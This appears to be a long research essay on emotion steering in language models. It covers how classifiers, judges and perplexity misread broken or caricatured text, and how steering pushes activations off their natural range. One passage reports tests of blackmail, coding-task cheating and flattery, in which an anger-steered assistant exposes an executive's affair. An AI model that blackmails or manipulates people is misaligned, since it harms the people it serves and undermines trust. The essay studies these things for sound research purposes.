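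These tests would help, but no single one can settle everything. As Williams acknowledges, a model playing a cheerful character would also interpret ambiguous sentences positively. And some philosophers think any mental states would belong to the character rather than to the underlying model. If they are right, a change of character would not show that the states were fictional.

### What Anthropic's narrower claim requires

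Sofroniew and colleagues can reply that most of these objections target a stronger claim than theirs, which is only that "models represent emotion concepts, and that these representations influence their behavior". A representation of the concept of fear should respond to a frightened user, a frightened character and a frightened assistant alike, so finding that it responds to all three doesn't count against their claim. Role-play doesn't either, because their definition of "functional emotions" covers behavior modeled on humans.

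This is a good reply to Williams's argument about functional valence, although readers can easily take the term "functional emotions" in the stronger sense. Williams quotes Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah describing internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease".

The narrower claim that a direction represents the concept of fear requires evidence of discriminant validity. The direction must distinguish fear from danger and from other unpleasant emotions, whoever is afraid. Valence may dominate the directions for different emotions, since related concepts should have related representations, but each direction must also preserve what makes its emotion different. Measuring every direction on texts about every emotion would test this, with added texts that vary the most easily confused concepts independently, such as danger without fear and fear without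 danger. This test would not settle whether the model has functional valence.

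## When is steered text emotional, and when is it broken or a caricature?

Even a direction that stands for exactly one emotion can produce bad text if researchers add too much of it. These invented sentences show three possible results of steering a model toward sadness while it describes a trip to buy bread:

| Outcome | Text | Emotion words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible emotional text | I picked up the seeded loaf she liked, then put it back and took a small one. | 0 |
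| Caricature | Every sorrowful step broke my heart, and I wept bitter tears of grief over the bread. | 4 |
| Broken text | sad sad grief the tears sorrow sorrow of grief sad | 8 |

Most readers would find the plausible text most convincingly sad. The caricature is fluent but overdone, and the broken text is barely language. A count of emotion words ranks the broken text as the saddest, followed by the caricature and then the plausible text.

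An emotion classifier can make the same mistake. It computes a score z for each emotion and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(sad) = exp(z_sad) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)]

An emotion classifier's probabilities always sum to 1, and it usually has no category for broken text. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) labels each steered sentence with whichever of six emotions or "neutral" scores highest. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) counts an output as a success if the intended emotion scores above 0.5. Both tests could accept a string of grief words and reject the sentence about the seeded loaf. A classifier of this kind failed on Keeman's vignettes without emotion words.

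A language model acting as judge can also find emotion in broken text. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B with several methods and had GPT-4o name the emotion in the output. With one method, GPT-4o named the intended emotion for 69.9% of the texts, although the texts averaged only 1.6 out of 5 for fluency and 1.2 for coherence. The researchers treat such cases as failures of the method and further analyze only cases with an average fluency of at least 4.

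Perplexity, a common automatic measure of fluency, catches some broken text and misses the rest. It measures how improbable a text is under a language model:

perplexity = exp(−[ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ] / n)

where pᵢ is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. If a text repeats one word and each repetition has a probability of 0.9, its perplexity is 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1, which looks excellent. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* compares perplexity at steering strengths of 0.005 and 0.05. In the base version of Llama 3.2 3B it rose from 14.9 to 1,870, a clear sign of broken text. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B it fell from 60.5 to 19.6 because the model repeated itself. But it fell even more steeply, from 29.8 to 5.0, in the base Gemma 2 2B, which the study classes as coherent. Low perplexity therefore can't distinguish repetition from good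 text. An emotion classifier still found a shift in the expected direction in 37 of the study's 40 comparisons.

### Joy and anger in blind ratings

Human ratings can separate emotion from damage if people rate the two independently. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) steered Llama 3 70B toward joy or anger while it responded to the prompt "Write one sentence." Three people rated 80 sentences in random order without knowing how the model had produced them. They scored each sentence's valence from 1 (strongly negative) to 10 (strongly positive) and its coherence from 1 (unintelligible) to 10 (natural prose).

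Choi and Weber produced half of the sentences by steering directly between anger and joy. For the other half, they combined a direction toward neutral with one from neutral to the target emotion.

| Steering | Valence | Coherence | Recognizable English words | Expletives among recognizable words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, direct | 7.88 | 8.68 | 100% | 0% |
| Joy, through neutral | 6.70 | 8.22 | 99% | 0% |
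| Anger, direct | 1.07 | 2.47 | 46% | 41% |
| Anger, through neutral | 1.08 | 2.40 | 53% | 43% |

Averaged over both methods, joy text scored 7.29 for valence and 8.45 for coherence, while anger text scored 1.08 and 2.43. The difference in valence is large, but the anger text was largely garbled profanity. With direct steering, more than half of its words weren't recognizable English and about 19% of all words (0.46 × 0.41) were expletives, so the raters had little besides the expletives to judge by.

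A valence scale can't show whether such text is angry, because disgust, despair or a random list of swear words would also score close to 1. The experiment shows that the anger direction strongly promotes hostile vocabulary, but not that the model can write an angry sentence when steered this way.

The raters saw no unsteered sentences, so we don't know how much of the joy sentences' score of 7.29 comes from steering. Chat models tend to sound cheerful anyway, so an unsteered sentence from this model might also score above the neutral value of 5.

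Choi and Weber used the same steering strength for every condition. At that strength, text steered toward joy stayed coherent and text steered toward anger did not, but weaker steering toward anger might have produced readable, angry sentences. They suspect that steering toward anger moves activations into regions the model never reaches by itself. Before the rating, they also removed near-duplicates and sentences with unsuitable lengths or tokenization errors, and a penalty on repeated words suppressed loops, so the unfiltered output may have been worse.

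### How comprehensibility changes with strength

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2025) ran a larger human evaluation with varying steering strengths in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They steered an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B with difference-of-means directions for six emotions, built from Reddit comments. They multiplied these directions by a strength from 0 to 0.35 and added them at every layer, so the strengths are not fractions of the activation's norm.

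The model responded to 19 prompts, such as a request to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s. Each of 190 participants read all the texts for one prompt, covering six emotions and eight steering strengths, in random order. They rated each text from 0 to 7 on comprehensibility and on the intensity of each of the six emotions. Each cell below gives the average intensity of the intended emotion, followed by comprehensibility.

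| Strength | Anger | Disgust | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 / 5.91 | 0.75 / 5.83 | 0.85 / 5.79 |
| 0.10 | 1.97 / 5.79 | 1.32 / 5.87 | 2.29 / 5.84 |
| 0.15 | 1.63 / 5.66 | 1.98 / 5.70 | 2.17 / 5.69 |
| 0.20 | 2.34 / 5.58 | 3.21 / 4.97 | 2.53 / 5.43 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 / 5.16 | 4.54 / 4.66 | 4.03 / 5.22 |
| 0.30 | 3.36 / 5.00 | 4.60 / 3.47 | 4.50 / 4.90 |
| 0.35 | 3.10 / 4.10 | 4.86 / 2.77 | 4.80 / 4.11 |

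Diallo and colleagues recommend a steering strength of about 0.15, which hardly changes comprehensibility. The emotion is still mild at that strength, averaging about 2 out of 7 for anger, disgust and fear. For disgust, raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.25 increases intensity by 2.56 points and lowers comprehensibility by 1.04. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.35 increases intensity by only 0.32 points and lowers comprehensibility by 1.89. The texts with the highest disgust ratings were also the hardest to understand.

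The other three emotions behaved differently. Joy rose from 2.57 without steering to 4.63 at a strength of 0.30, then fell to 3.83. Sadness rose from 1.35 to 3.68, then fell slightly to 3.54. For both, comprehensibility declined only a little, at the highest strengths. Steering toward surprise reduced comprehensibility about as steeply as steering toward disgust, without increasing perceived surprise (1.47 without steering and 1.18 at the highest strength).

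Joy's rating of 2.57 was the highest of any emotion in unsteered text. This supports the suspicion that some of the positive valence in Choi and Weber's joy sentences was present without steering.

Diallo and colleagues also scored the texts with an emotion classifier. Its scores for disgust and fear approached the maximum of 1, while average human ratings never exceeded 5 out of 7 for any emotion. In texts steered toward anger, the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just above 0.5. Human raters saw both emotions in these texts, with ratings of 3.10 for anger and 2.68 for disgust at the highest steering strength. The classifier can't give both emotions high scores because its probabilities must sum to 1.

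Across the eight strengths, the classifier's scores correlated with human ratings at an average of 0.776, with surprise at 0.157 and the other emotions between 0.758 and 0.985. The paper's abstract presents this average as agreement about text quality and concludes that automatic scoring can substitute for human judgments of quality, but the correlations are between ratings of emotion. The paper also has separate evidence on quality, since comprehensibility scores from the model that wrote the texts declined at about the same strengths as human scores.

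Diallo and colleagues define style as how something is said, with the facts unchanged, but in the printed examples steering changes the story as well as the tone. Neither scale measures this change. Without steering, the 1980s family eats spaghetti and laughs at sitcoms. When the text is steered toward anger, the parents can't afford a washing machine. When it is steered toward sadness at 0.35, the father works long hours for little pay, the mother is overwhelmed, and the children feel forgotten and unloved. That text is fluent, but giving every family member a misfortune comes close to caricature.

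### Rising emotion scores at strengths from 5 to 50

Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, report that emotional expression keeps increasing over a much wider range of strengths. They steered three models toward eight emotions and had GPT-4o score how strongly each answer expressed the intended one. These are the averages for Qwen2.5 7B:

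| Strength | Emotion score (0–100) | Embedding similarity to unsteered answer | Similarity according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.5 | 1.000 | 100 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 0.918 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 0.887 | 86.9 |
| 50 | 84.2 | 0.801 | 76.8 |

The strengths are lengths of the added vector, so 50 here can't be compared with 0.35 in the study by Diallo and colleagues.

Yong and colleagues write that steering largely preserves fluency and coherence, and that the text doesn't become repetitive or incoherent even at high strengths. Their measurements across strengths don't test this, because they cover only emotion and similarity of meaning. A garbled answer can still be similar in meaning if it has the right content words, and similarity can also be low for a fluent answer that gives different advice.

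The similarity scores also lack a useful baseline, because the values of 1.000 and 100 come from comparing unsteered answers with themselves. The model chose its words partly at random, so two unsteered answers to the same question would also differ. Comparing such pairs would show how much of the drop to 0.918 comes from steering.

In a second experiment, a small network chose the steering strength for each of 500 counseling questions. A judge scored the answers for semantic completeness, which included coherence. The score fell from 76.24 to 76.20 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 85.04 to 84.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. This is some evidence that steering can preserve coherence at suitable strengths, but not that it does so at a strength of 50.

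The method may also favor emotional vocabulary. Yong and colleagues add the direction after the last layer, where the model is about to compute a score for each possible next word. If W is the matrix that produces those scores, and we ignore a final rescaling, then

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

Each word therefore gets the same bonus or penalty at every step, given by its entry in αWv. A preference for certain words is not enough to produce sentences like the one about the seeded loaf.

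The judge's instructions reward the same vocabulary, reserving scores above 80 for intense, unmistakable expression with vivid emotional language or imagery. The invented caricature about bread would therefore score very high. GPT-4o's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.75 on average, but the human raters used the same instructions, so they would have rewarded caricature too.

### Why coherence scores miss caricature

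Adding a coherence score removes much of the broken text but leaves caricature in place. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) gives typical instructions for a judge. A score of 0 means the output isn't valid English, 50 means it is rambling, and 100 means it "shows that the model clearly understood the question" and has no signs of confusion. The judge should ignore whether the answer is correct. A customer service reply that expresses grief over a late parcel, as if someone had died, could therefore score 100.

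Sun and Zhang steered Qwen2.5 7B toward altruism and forgiveness rather than emotions, but they describe the same kind of exaggeration. At high strengths, they noticed that the model's answers became grandiose, more alike and less coherent. In a game where the model decides how much money to offer as an apology, a judge's ratings of its altruism tripled, while the amount it offered rose by only half. The judge seems to have responded mainly to the model's rhetoric.

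Steering may be particularly good at producing exaggeration. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested 53 traits in two models, and the traits that steering increased most were mainly exaggerated, emotional and attention-grabbing styles. In one model, steering raised the score for "hyperbolic" by 42.3 points on average, the largest increase of any trait, while "respectful" changed by −1.6. Part of this difference arises because a model that is already respectful has little room to become more so. The result doesn't show that emotion directions contain hyperbole, but scoring emotionally steered text for hyperbole would be an easy way to check.

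Researchers could also have people rate caricature directly, by asking whether someone in that situation might plausibly write the text rather than how sad it is. A single text can be misleading because a believable character might mourn extravagantly. Caricature is clearer across many prompts, when a late parcel, a lost election and a burnt dinner all produce text about broken hearts and endless tears. Counting how often the same phrases occur in answers to unrelated prompts would reveal this pattern even if every answer were coherent.

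### Faults in word counts and judges

Some measurement errors are unrelated to exaggeration. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) used neutral prompts ending in "I feel:" and steered along a direction that other researchers had associated with pain. Without steering, none of ten completions contained negative self-evaluative words such as "guilty" or "worthless". The count rose to 3 of ten at a steering strength of 0.3 times the activation's norm, 9 at 0.6 and 10 at 0.9.

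In 5 of the 9 matches at strength 0.6 and 6 of the 10 at 0.9, however, the words appeared in lists of options that the model had written, such as "a) Guilty b) Happy", and didn't describe anyone's feelings. Without these cases, 4 of 10 completions match at both strengths, so matches no longer increase with strength. The remaining effect may be real, because a fear direction and a random direction produced at most one match in 10 completions. But none of the 160 completions examined contained a word for physical pain, and Ferrara concludes that the direction makes the text self-deprecating rather than descriptive of pain.

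Word counts can also fail because of a programming mistake. Presa and Oliveira searched for emotion words by their first few letters, but their pattern for boredom matched only the isolated string "bor", so it missed "bored", "boring" and "boredom". Similar mistakes led to undercounts for 7 of 12 emotions. Accepting any word that starts with "bor" would overcount boredom by including "border" and "borrow". Presa and Oliveira now list the full word forms and test the search on each one. Even a correct list would count "not bored" as boredom.

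Judges make errors with synonyms. Presa and Oliveira found that a single language model would mark a text as wrong if it expressed dread instead of horror, frustration instead of confusion, or awkwardness instead of embarrassment. They therefore used five models and required at least three to agree. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

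10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 5.8%

If all five judges make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 20%. Presa and Oliveira saw such a shared mistake when they steered with a randomly chosen feature as a control. The output was incoherent, and the panel classified it as "confusion" in 6 of 7 cases. An extra option, such as "too garbled to judge", would let the judges report incoherent text instead of assigning it an emotion.

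### Choosing a strength

The following invented numbers describe steering toward sadness. They give a coherence score from 0 to 100 and the share of texts that blind raters consider believable for the situation. The last row is for the unsteered model when asked to write sadly.

| Condition | Emotion words per 100 words | Classified as sad | Coherence | Believable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 0 | 0.5 | 5% | 95 | 92% |
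| Strength 0.04 | 1 | 25% | 95 | 90% |
| Strength 0.08 | 2 | 60% | 94 | 84% |
| Strength 0.12 | 5 | 88% | 92 | 40% |
| Strength 0.16 | 12 | 97% | 70 | 12% |
| Strength 0.20 | 30 | 99% | 20 | 2% |
| Plain instruction | 3 | 85% | 95 | 80% |

Anyone who looks only at emotion words or the classifier would choose 0.20, where the text is broken. Someone who also requires a coherence of at least 90 would choose 0.12, where most of the text is fluent but a caricature.

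What matters is the share of texts that are both sad and believable. If p is the share classified as sad and q the share that is believable, then this share, J, lies in the range

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(p, q)

At a strength of 0.08, J is between 44% and 60%. At 0.12 it is between 28% and 40%, and at every other strength it is at most 25%. So 0.08 is the best choice in this table, however the two properties overlap. Recording both properties for each text would give J directly. The raters should also judge sadness themselves, because the classifier may miss sad texts that contain no emotion words.

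If researchers pick the best of several steering strengths and report its score on the same prompts, the result is exaggerated, so they need new prompts for the final test. They also need to choose a strength separately for each emotion. In the ratings collected by Diallo and colleagues, a strength of 0.30 left the comprehensibility of text steered toward anger at 5.00 but reduced that of text steered toward disgust to 3.47.

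### Comparison with a plain instruction

In the invented table, between 65% and 80% of the texts written under a plain instruction are both sad and believable, a higher share than at any steering strength. Real studies need this comparison because it shows what the same model can write without steering. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* uses a typical instruction, which tells the model to respond "as if you are feeling" the emotion and to express it clearly.

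Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared instructions and steering on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows some of their results. Steering strength is again the length of the added vector, and GPT-4o judged the emotion.

| Method | Intended emotion | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | not reported | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Instruction, high intensity | 77.5% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Instruction with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
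| Steering two middle layers, strength 5.0 | 74.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Steering all layers, strength 0.55 | 72.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Steering all layers, strength 0.80 | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The strongest steering scores highest on emotion, but its coherence score of 1.7 suggests that much of the text is broken, and it fails the study's fluency requirement. Among the other methods, a plain instruction conveys the emotion slightly more often than steering and produces more coherent text. However, Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that steering allows finer control over intensity.

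Instructions can produce caricature too, particularly if they tell the model to express an emotion clearly or intensely. Raters should therefore judge exaggeration in both steered and instructed text, without knowing which is which. The fairest comparison matches the two for intensity, for example by softening the instruction with words like "slightly" until people find the emotion as strong as in the steered text.

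A direction that does worse in this comparison may still represent the emotion. Adding the same vector at every token is crude and could spoil the text even if the direction were exactly right. But the comparison can help separate the effects of an emotion from those of the intervention. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered two Llama models and found that emotional and creative styles were easy to induce, but steering toward them greatly reduced the accuracy of the models' answers. After comparing steering with simple prompting, the study attributes the loss mainly to the intervention rather than to the styles. If a model answers worse when steered toward anger but not when told to write angrily, the errors are poor evidence that anger impairs its reasoning.

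## Does steering push the model into states it never reaches by itself?

Steering can push a model's activations off-distribution, making them unlike any it computes from ordinary text, even when the output still reads well. This matters because researchers usually steer a model to learn how it works without steering, and its response to a state it never enters by itself may be poor evidence of that.

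### How far a push moves the activation

Suppose researchers add a vector that is perpendicular to the activation and half as long. If the activation has length 1, the new length and the angle of the turn are

√(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12 and arctan(0.5) ≈ 27°

The push makes the activation 12% longer and turns it by 27 degrees. Whether that is a large change depends on how much activations from ordinary texts vary along the same direction. If their standard deviation were 2% of the activation's length (an invented figure), a push of half that length would equal 0.5/0.02 = 25 standard deviations.

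| Push, as a share of the activation's length | Added length | Turn | Standard deviations, if the spread is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 0.6° | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 2.9° | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5.7° | 5 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 27° | 25 |

The ablation results in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* put an upper limit on how much activations vary without steering along a typical emotion dimension in two Qwen models. The seven dimensions of the emotion subspace together held 4.66% of an activation's squared length in the smaller model and 8.10% in the larger. Dividing by seven and taking the square root gives about 8% and 11% of the activation's length for a typical dimension. Part of this is the same in every text, so the standard deviation must be smaller. In these models, a push of 0.05 times the activation's length is therefore at least about half a standard deviation, and a push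 of 0.5 times is at least about five.

### What normalization changes

Attention and feed-forward units don't read the residual stream directly. In most current models, a normalization step first rescales each activation to a standard length. This removes the extra 12% but not the 27-degree turn. If the activation h and the direction u both have length 1 and are perpendicular, the units receive

(h + αu) / √(1 + α²)

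apart from a constant factor and some fixed weights. At α = 0.5, the original activation shrinks to 0.89 of its former size and the push contributes 0.45. Everything else the activation encodes, such as grammar and topic, becomes 11% weaker. At α = 2 it becomes 55% weaker. At very high strengths the units receive nearly the same input for every text, which may be one reason why strongly steered models repeat themselves.

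Shrinking a steered activation back to its original length is therefore a weak remedy. In the invented example, the activation would still lie 22 standard deviations from the mean along u.

The added vector also stays in the residual stream, where later layers receive it as input. The stream's norm usually grows from layer to layer, so a vector added early makes up a smaller share of the stream later, unless other layers amplify it.

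### Strengths in use, and an effect that reverses

Published steering strengths cover the whole range of the table. Sofroniew and colleagues steered at 0.5 of the average norm across several middle layers to test Claude's preferences between activities. In their tests of blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery, they used strengths between −0.1 and 0.1. The Qwen study used 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05 of each token's own norm at a single layer. These numbers are only roughly comparable, because the preference experiment steered only the tokens describing an activity, while the blackmail test steered throughout.

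Even between −0.1 and 0.1, the effect of steering toward "angry" on blackmail reversed. The rate of blackmail rose up to a strength of about 0.025 and fell at higher strengths. At 0.1, the assistant angrily revealed the executive's affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage over him. After reading the transcripts, Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that extreme anger seems to disrupt planning.

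Rage makes people act rashly, so the direction may have produced more of what people associate with anger. But a strong push could also damage the model's planning, whatever the direction represents. Researchers could check this by steering with other directions at 0.1 and by giving the model an unrelated planning task. Part of the reversal also comes from the measure, since exposing the affair doesn't count as blackmail. A count of all harmful uses of the secret might keep rising with strength. An experiment at 0.1 alone would lead to a different conclusion about anger than one at 0.025 alone.

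### Emotions on a curve

Steering moves activations in a straight line, so if emotions lie along a curve, it can push activations away from those the model produces by itself. Choi and Weber found signs of a curve in Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B. They trained a classifier for each pair of emotions, used its accuracy as the distance between them, and mapped the emotions to fit those distances. The map was V-shaped, with neutral text at the bottom, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. Human ratings can form the same shape, because very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions both tend to be high in arousal.

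Choi and Weber then used Isomap, which measures distance along a path of short steps between neighboring emotions. On a one-dimensional map, Isomap preserved neighborhoods better than straight-line distances did, by about 0.16 in Gemma and 0.13 in Mistral on a scale from 0 to 1. With more dimensions, the difference was generally below 0.03. They describe the curvature as modest and still consider straight-line methods useful.

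Some of the bend could come from using accuracy as a distance, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Suppose classifiers separate joy from neutral and neutral from anger with 95% accuracy each. The three could lie on a straight line only if joy and anger were 190% apart, so they have to form a triangle. Choi and Weber report that their main findings also hold with cosine distances, so the limit on accuracy probably isn't the whole explanation.

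A simplified map shows why the curve could matter. With valence on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical one, anger is at (−1, 1), neutral at (0, 0) and joy at (1, 1), so the three points form a V. The midpoint between anger and joy is (0, 1), an intense state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If few texts have activations there, later layers may handle such activations badly. A path from anger to joy through neutral would stay on the V.

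Choi and Weber tried to follow such a path by steering through neutral. For anger, they combined a vector from joy to neutral with one from neutral to anger. The resulting text contained slightly more recognizable words than text from direct steering, but readers found it no more coherent.

This is weak evidence against the curve, because the method may not have followed it. If both vectors are added at the same layer, the model receives only their sum, which is another straight push. The activation also probably started closer to neutral than to joy, because the prompt contained no emotion, so a vector from joy to neutral would push it past neutral.

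The size of the push can't explain the incoherence by itself. The direct pushes toward joy and anger had equal lengths and opposite directions, yet only the push toward anger made the text incoherent. In a chat model, natural activations may extend further toward joy than toward anger. Choi and Weber suggest that training the model as an assistant may have weakened its representations of negative emotions.

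Following a curve has worked better on a simpler problem. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" When the researchers steered along a curve fitted to natural activations, the outputs resembled those of the unsteered model more closely than under straight-line steering. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes a measure of this resemblance called naturalness energy:

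E = ∫ d(t) dt

where d(t) is the distance from the output at point t on the steering path to the range of plausible outputs. A low value shows that the outputs stay plausible along the whole path, but the activations could still be unusual.

### How far are steered activations from natural ones?

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared natural activations with those produced by three common interventions, including patching with a difference of means. It used the earth mover's distance, the average distance that the points in one cloud must travel to reproduce another. For all three interventions, this distance was greater than the baseline for natural activations.

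They also show that combining parts of two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. If natural activations fill a disk of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and outside the disk.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering does. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered activation has probability zero of landing on one of them. The proof also holds for a shift of a millionth of the activation's length, so it doesn't show whether some prompt produces a nearby activation. Mishra and colleagues leave that question open.

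In their experiments, they steered three small models along directions for refusal and for an "evil" persona, then searched the whole vocabulary for tokens that would produce the same activations. The search recovered every prompt from its unsteered activations, but with steered activations it always failed at the first token. The closest match was usually the token already in the prompt, so steering had generally not made one token's activations resemble another's.

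Mishra and colleagues also put up to 64 examples of the steered behavior in the prompt. With enough examples, one model often copied the behavior, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. However, a long prompt changes activations in many ways, and the distance measure includes all of those changes. For emotion, a more informative test would compare a model's scores along the "sad" direction when researchers steer it toward sadness with its scores when they ask it to write sadly.

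### A natural change as the unit

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering with the change a prompt causes. They steered one model to put verbs in the past tense and another to translate English into Spanish. For each prompt, they measured how far the last token's activation moved when the worked examples were correct instead of shuffled. The effects below are shares of the gain from using the correct prompt's activations at the steered layer and all later layers.

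| | Qwen, past tense | Llama, translation |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of the natural change | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Length of the steering vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Effect of the full vector | 54% | 82% |
| Effect of the vector at natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Effect of the natural activation at the steered layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change, and they had almost no effect when scaled down to its length. Inserting the natural activation at that layer didn't produce the effect either, so the full-length vectors can't have worked by recreating that activation. In Qwen, three other directions of the same length, all built from real prompts, had effects of 61% to 67%, larger than that of the intended direction. In Llama, no comparison direction had an effect above 9%.

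Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, so the ratios may not be typical. Researchers could apply the same method to emotion by measuring how far the activation moves between a vignette and its matched neutral text, then reporting the steering vector's length as a multiple of that distance.

### How an edit can wake an unused pathway

An unnatural activation does no harm if later layers ignore the unnatural part. Grant and colleagues give the simplest case, a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W. If Wv = 0, then adding v changes nothing, however long v is. The danger is a pathway that ordinary text never activates but an edit does. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described such a case, known as the subspace-patching illusion. A model with two numbers per activation shows the idea:

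1. The first number is 1 for angry texts and −1 for calm ones, but later layers ignore it and get their information about anger elsewhere.
2. The second number is 0 for every text. If it ever rose to 1, later layers would produce angry text.
3. Researchers test the diagonal direction u = (0.71, 0.71). Angry texts score 0.71 along it and calm texts −0.71, so it separates them perfectly.
4. They raise the calm text's score along u to 0.71 and leave the rest of its activation unchanged. This turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1).
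5. The second number is now 1, and the model writes angrily.

All the information is in the first number, but only the second has an effect. The researchers might therefore wrongly conclude that the model normally uses u to represent anger. The score along u never left its natural range.

A difference of means avoids this problem because it would be (2, 0), and steering along it would do nothing. A search for the most effective direction could easily pick the diagonal. But a large enough push along a direction that the model uses can also activate an unused pathway.

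Wu and colleagues disputed how common the illusion is in practice. To study the problem with known answers, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted unused pathways in four language models. Each planted unit computes

max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer and b is slightly above the highest value of u · x on any test prompt. The units are silent on all those prompts and respond only if an intervention pushes u · x above b. Switching them off reveals which interventions depended on them. The interventions included patches and difference-of-means pushes up to five times the natural difference, and the tasks were choosing "he" or "she" and matching a verb to its subject.

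Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect misleading interventions. Liu and Chen tested whether distance to the nearest natural activation could identify, among interventions that produced the intended answer, those that needed a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, the AUROC was only 0.21 to 0.46, which means the misleading successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the sound ones. The AUROC never exceeded 0.62 on either task.

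A test of later layers worked better. Liu and Chen repeated each intervention while keeping neurons in later layers within their range on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The size of this drop identified the misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. The AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when the pathway spread its effect over 128 neurons that each stayed in range.

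In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. The share was about 30% on the verb task in Qwen2.5 7B, but only when Liu and Chen excluded the main directions of natural variation and then searched for an effective direction. Most emotion directions come from averages rather than such a search, which should lower the risk. The tasks were about grammar and pronouns, though, so these figures can't be used to estimate the rate for emotion steering.

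### Keeping the intervention natural

One precaution is to choose the final score instead of the size of the push:

h′ = h + (s − u · h)u

Here u has length one and s is a score that real emotional texts reach, such as their 90th percentile. A text that already scores high then gets a smaller push. This prevents extreme scores along u, but the diagonal example would still pass the check. The same concern applies to ablation, which sets the score to zero. If ordinary scores range from 40 to 60, zero is far outside that range, and replacing the score with the average would be a smaller change.

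A whole activation patched in from a real text is natural on its own, but it may not fit the surrounding tokens, which come from a different text. It also brings along everything in the activation besides the emotion. Patching in only the emotional part leaves out this other content but can produce a combination that never occurs naturally, as in the disk example.

A report of distance should account for the natural spread in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance does this:

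D = √[(h′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ)]

where μ is the average natural activation and Σ records how natural activations vary. Starting from the average, a push of 0.5 gives a distance of 25 where the spread is 2% and 2.5 where it is 20%. A large distance is a reason for caution, but Liu and Chen's results show that a small one doesn't prove that the model used its normal mechanism. In their tests, the Mahalanobis distance also gave inconsistent results across models and tasks.

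Researchers can also look for a graded effect at small strengths. In the smaller Qwen model, steering with the cleaned valence direction changed the preference for "positive" on film reviews by 0.160, 0.400 and 0.799 at strengths of 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. The effect was almost exactly proportional to the strength. But the median effect of random directions was also proportional, at 0.008, 0.021 and 0.042. Small changes to the input of a smooth function nearly always have proportional effects, so this pattern is evidence against a sudden breakdown but not evidence that the direction represents valence.

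An average over many texts can also hide sudden jumps. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural activations lie in separate basins and that later layers return slightly disturbed ones to their basin. Steering would then work by moving an activation into another basin, so as steering strength increases, the effect on each text should stay small and then jump. If the jumps came at different strengths for different texts, the average could still rise smoothly. *Why Steering Works* (2026) instead assumes that output gradually becomes less reliable as activations move away from natural ones. Plotting the effect for each text separately would help decide between these accounts.

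### What an unnatural push can still reveal

Unnatural interventions can still be informative. A doctor can find out which muscle a nerve controls by stimulating it with an electric current, even though nerves never receive such a current in daily life. Similarly, if a strong push along one direction produces calm text and equally strong pushes along others don't, that direction has some connection to calm writing. Grant and colleagues make the related point that whether an unnatural activation is harmful depends on the claim. It weakens the claim that the model itself produces calm text by moving along that direction, but not the claim that researchers can use the direction to control the model.

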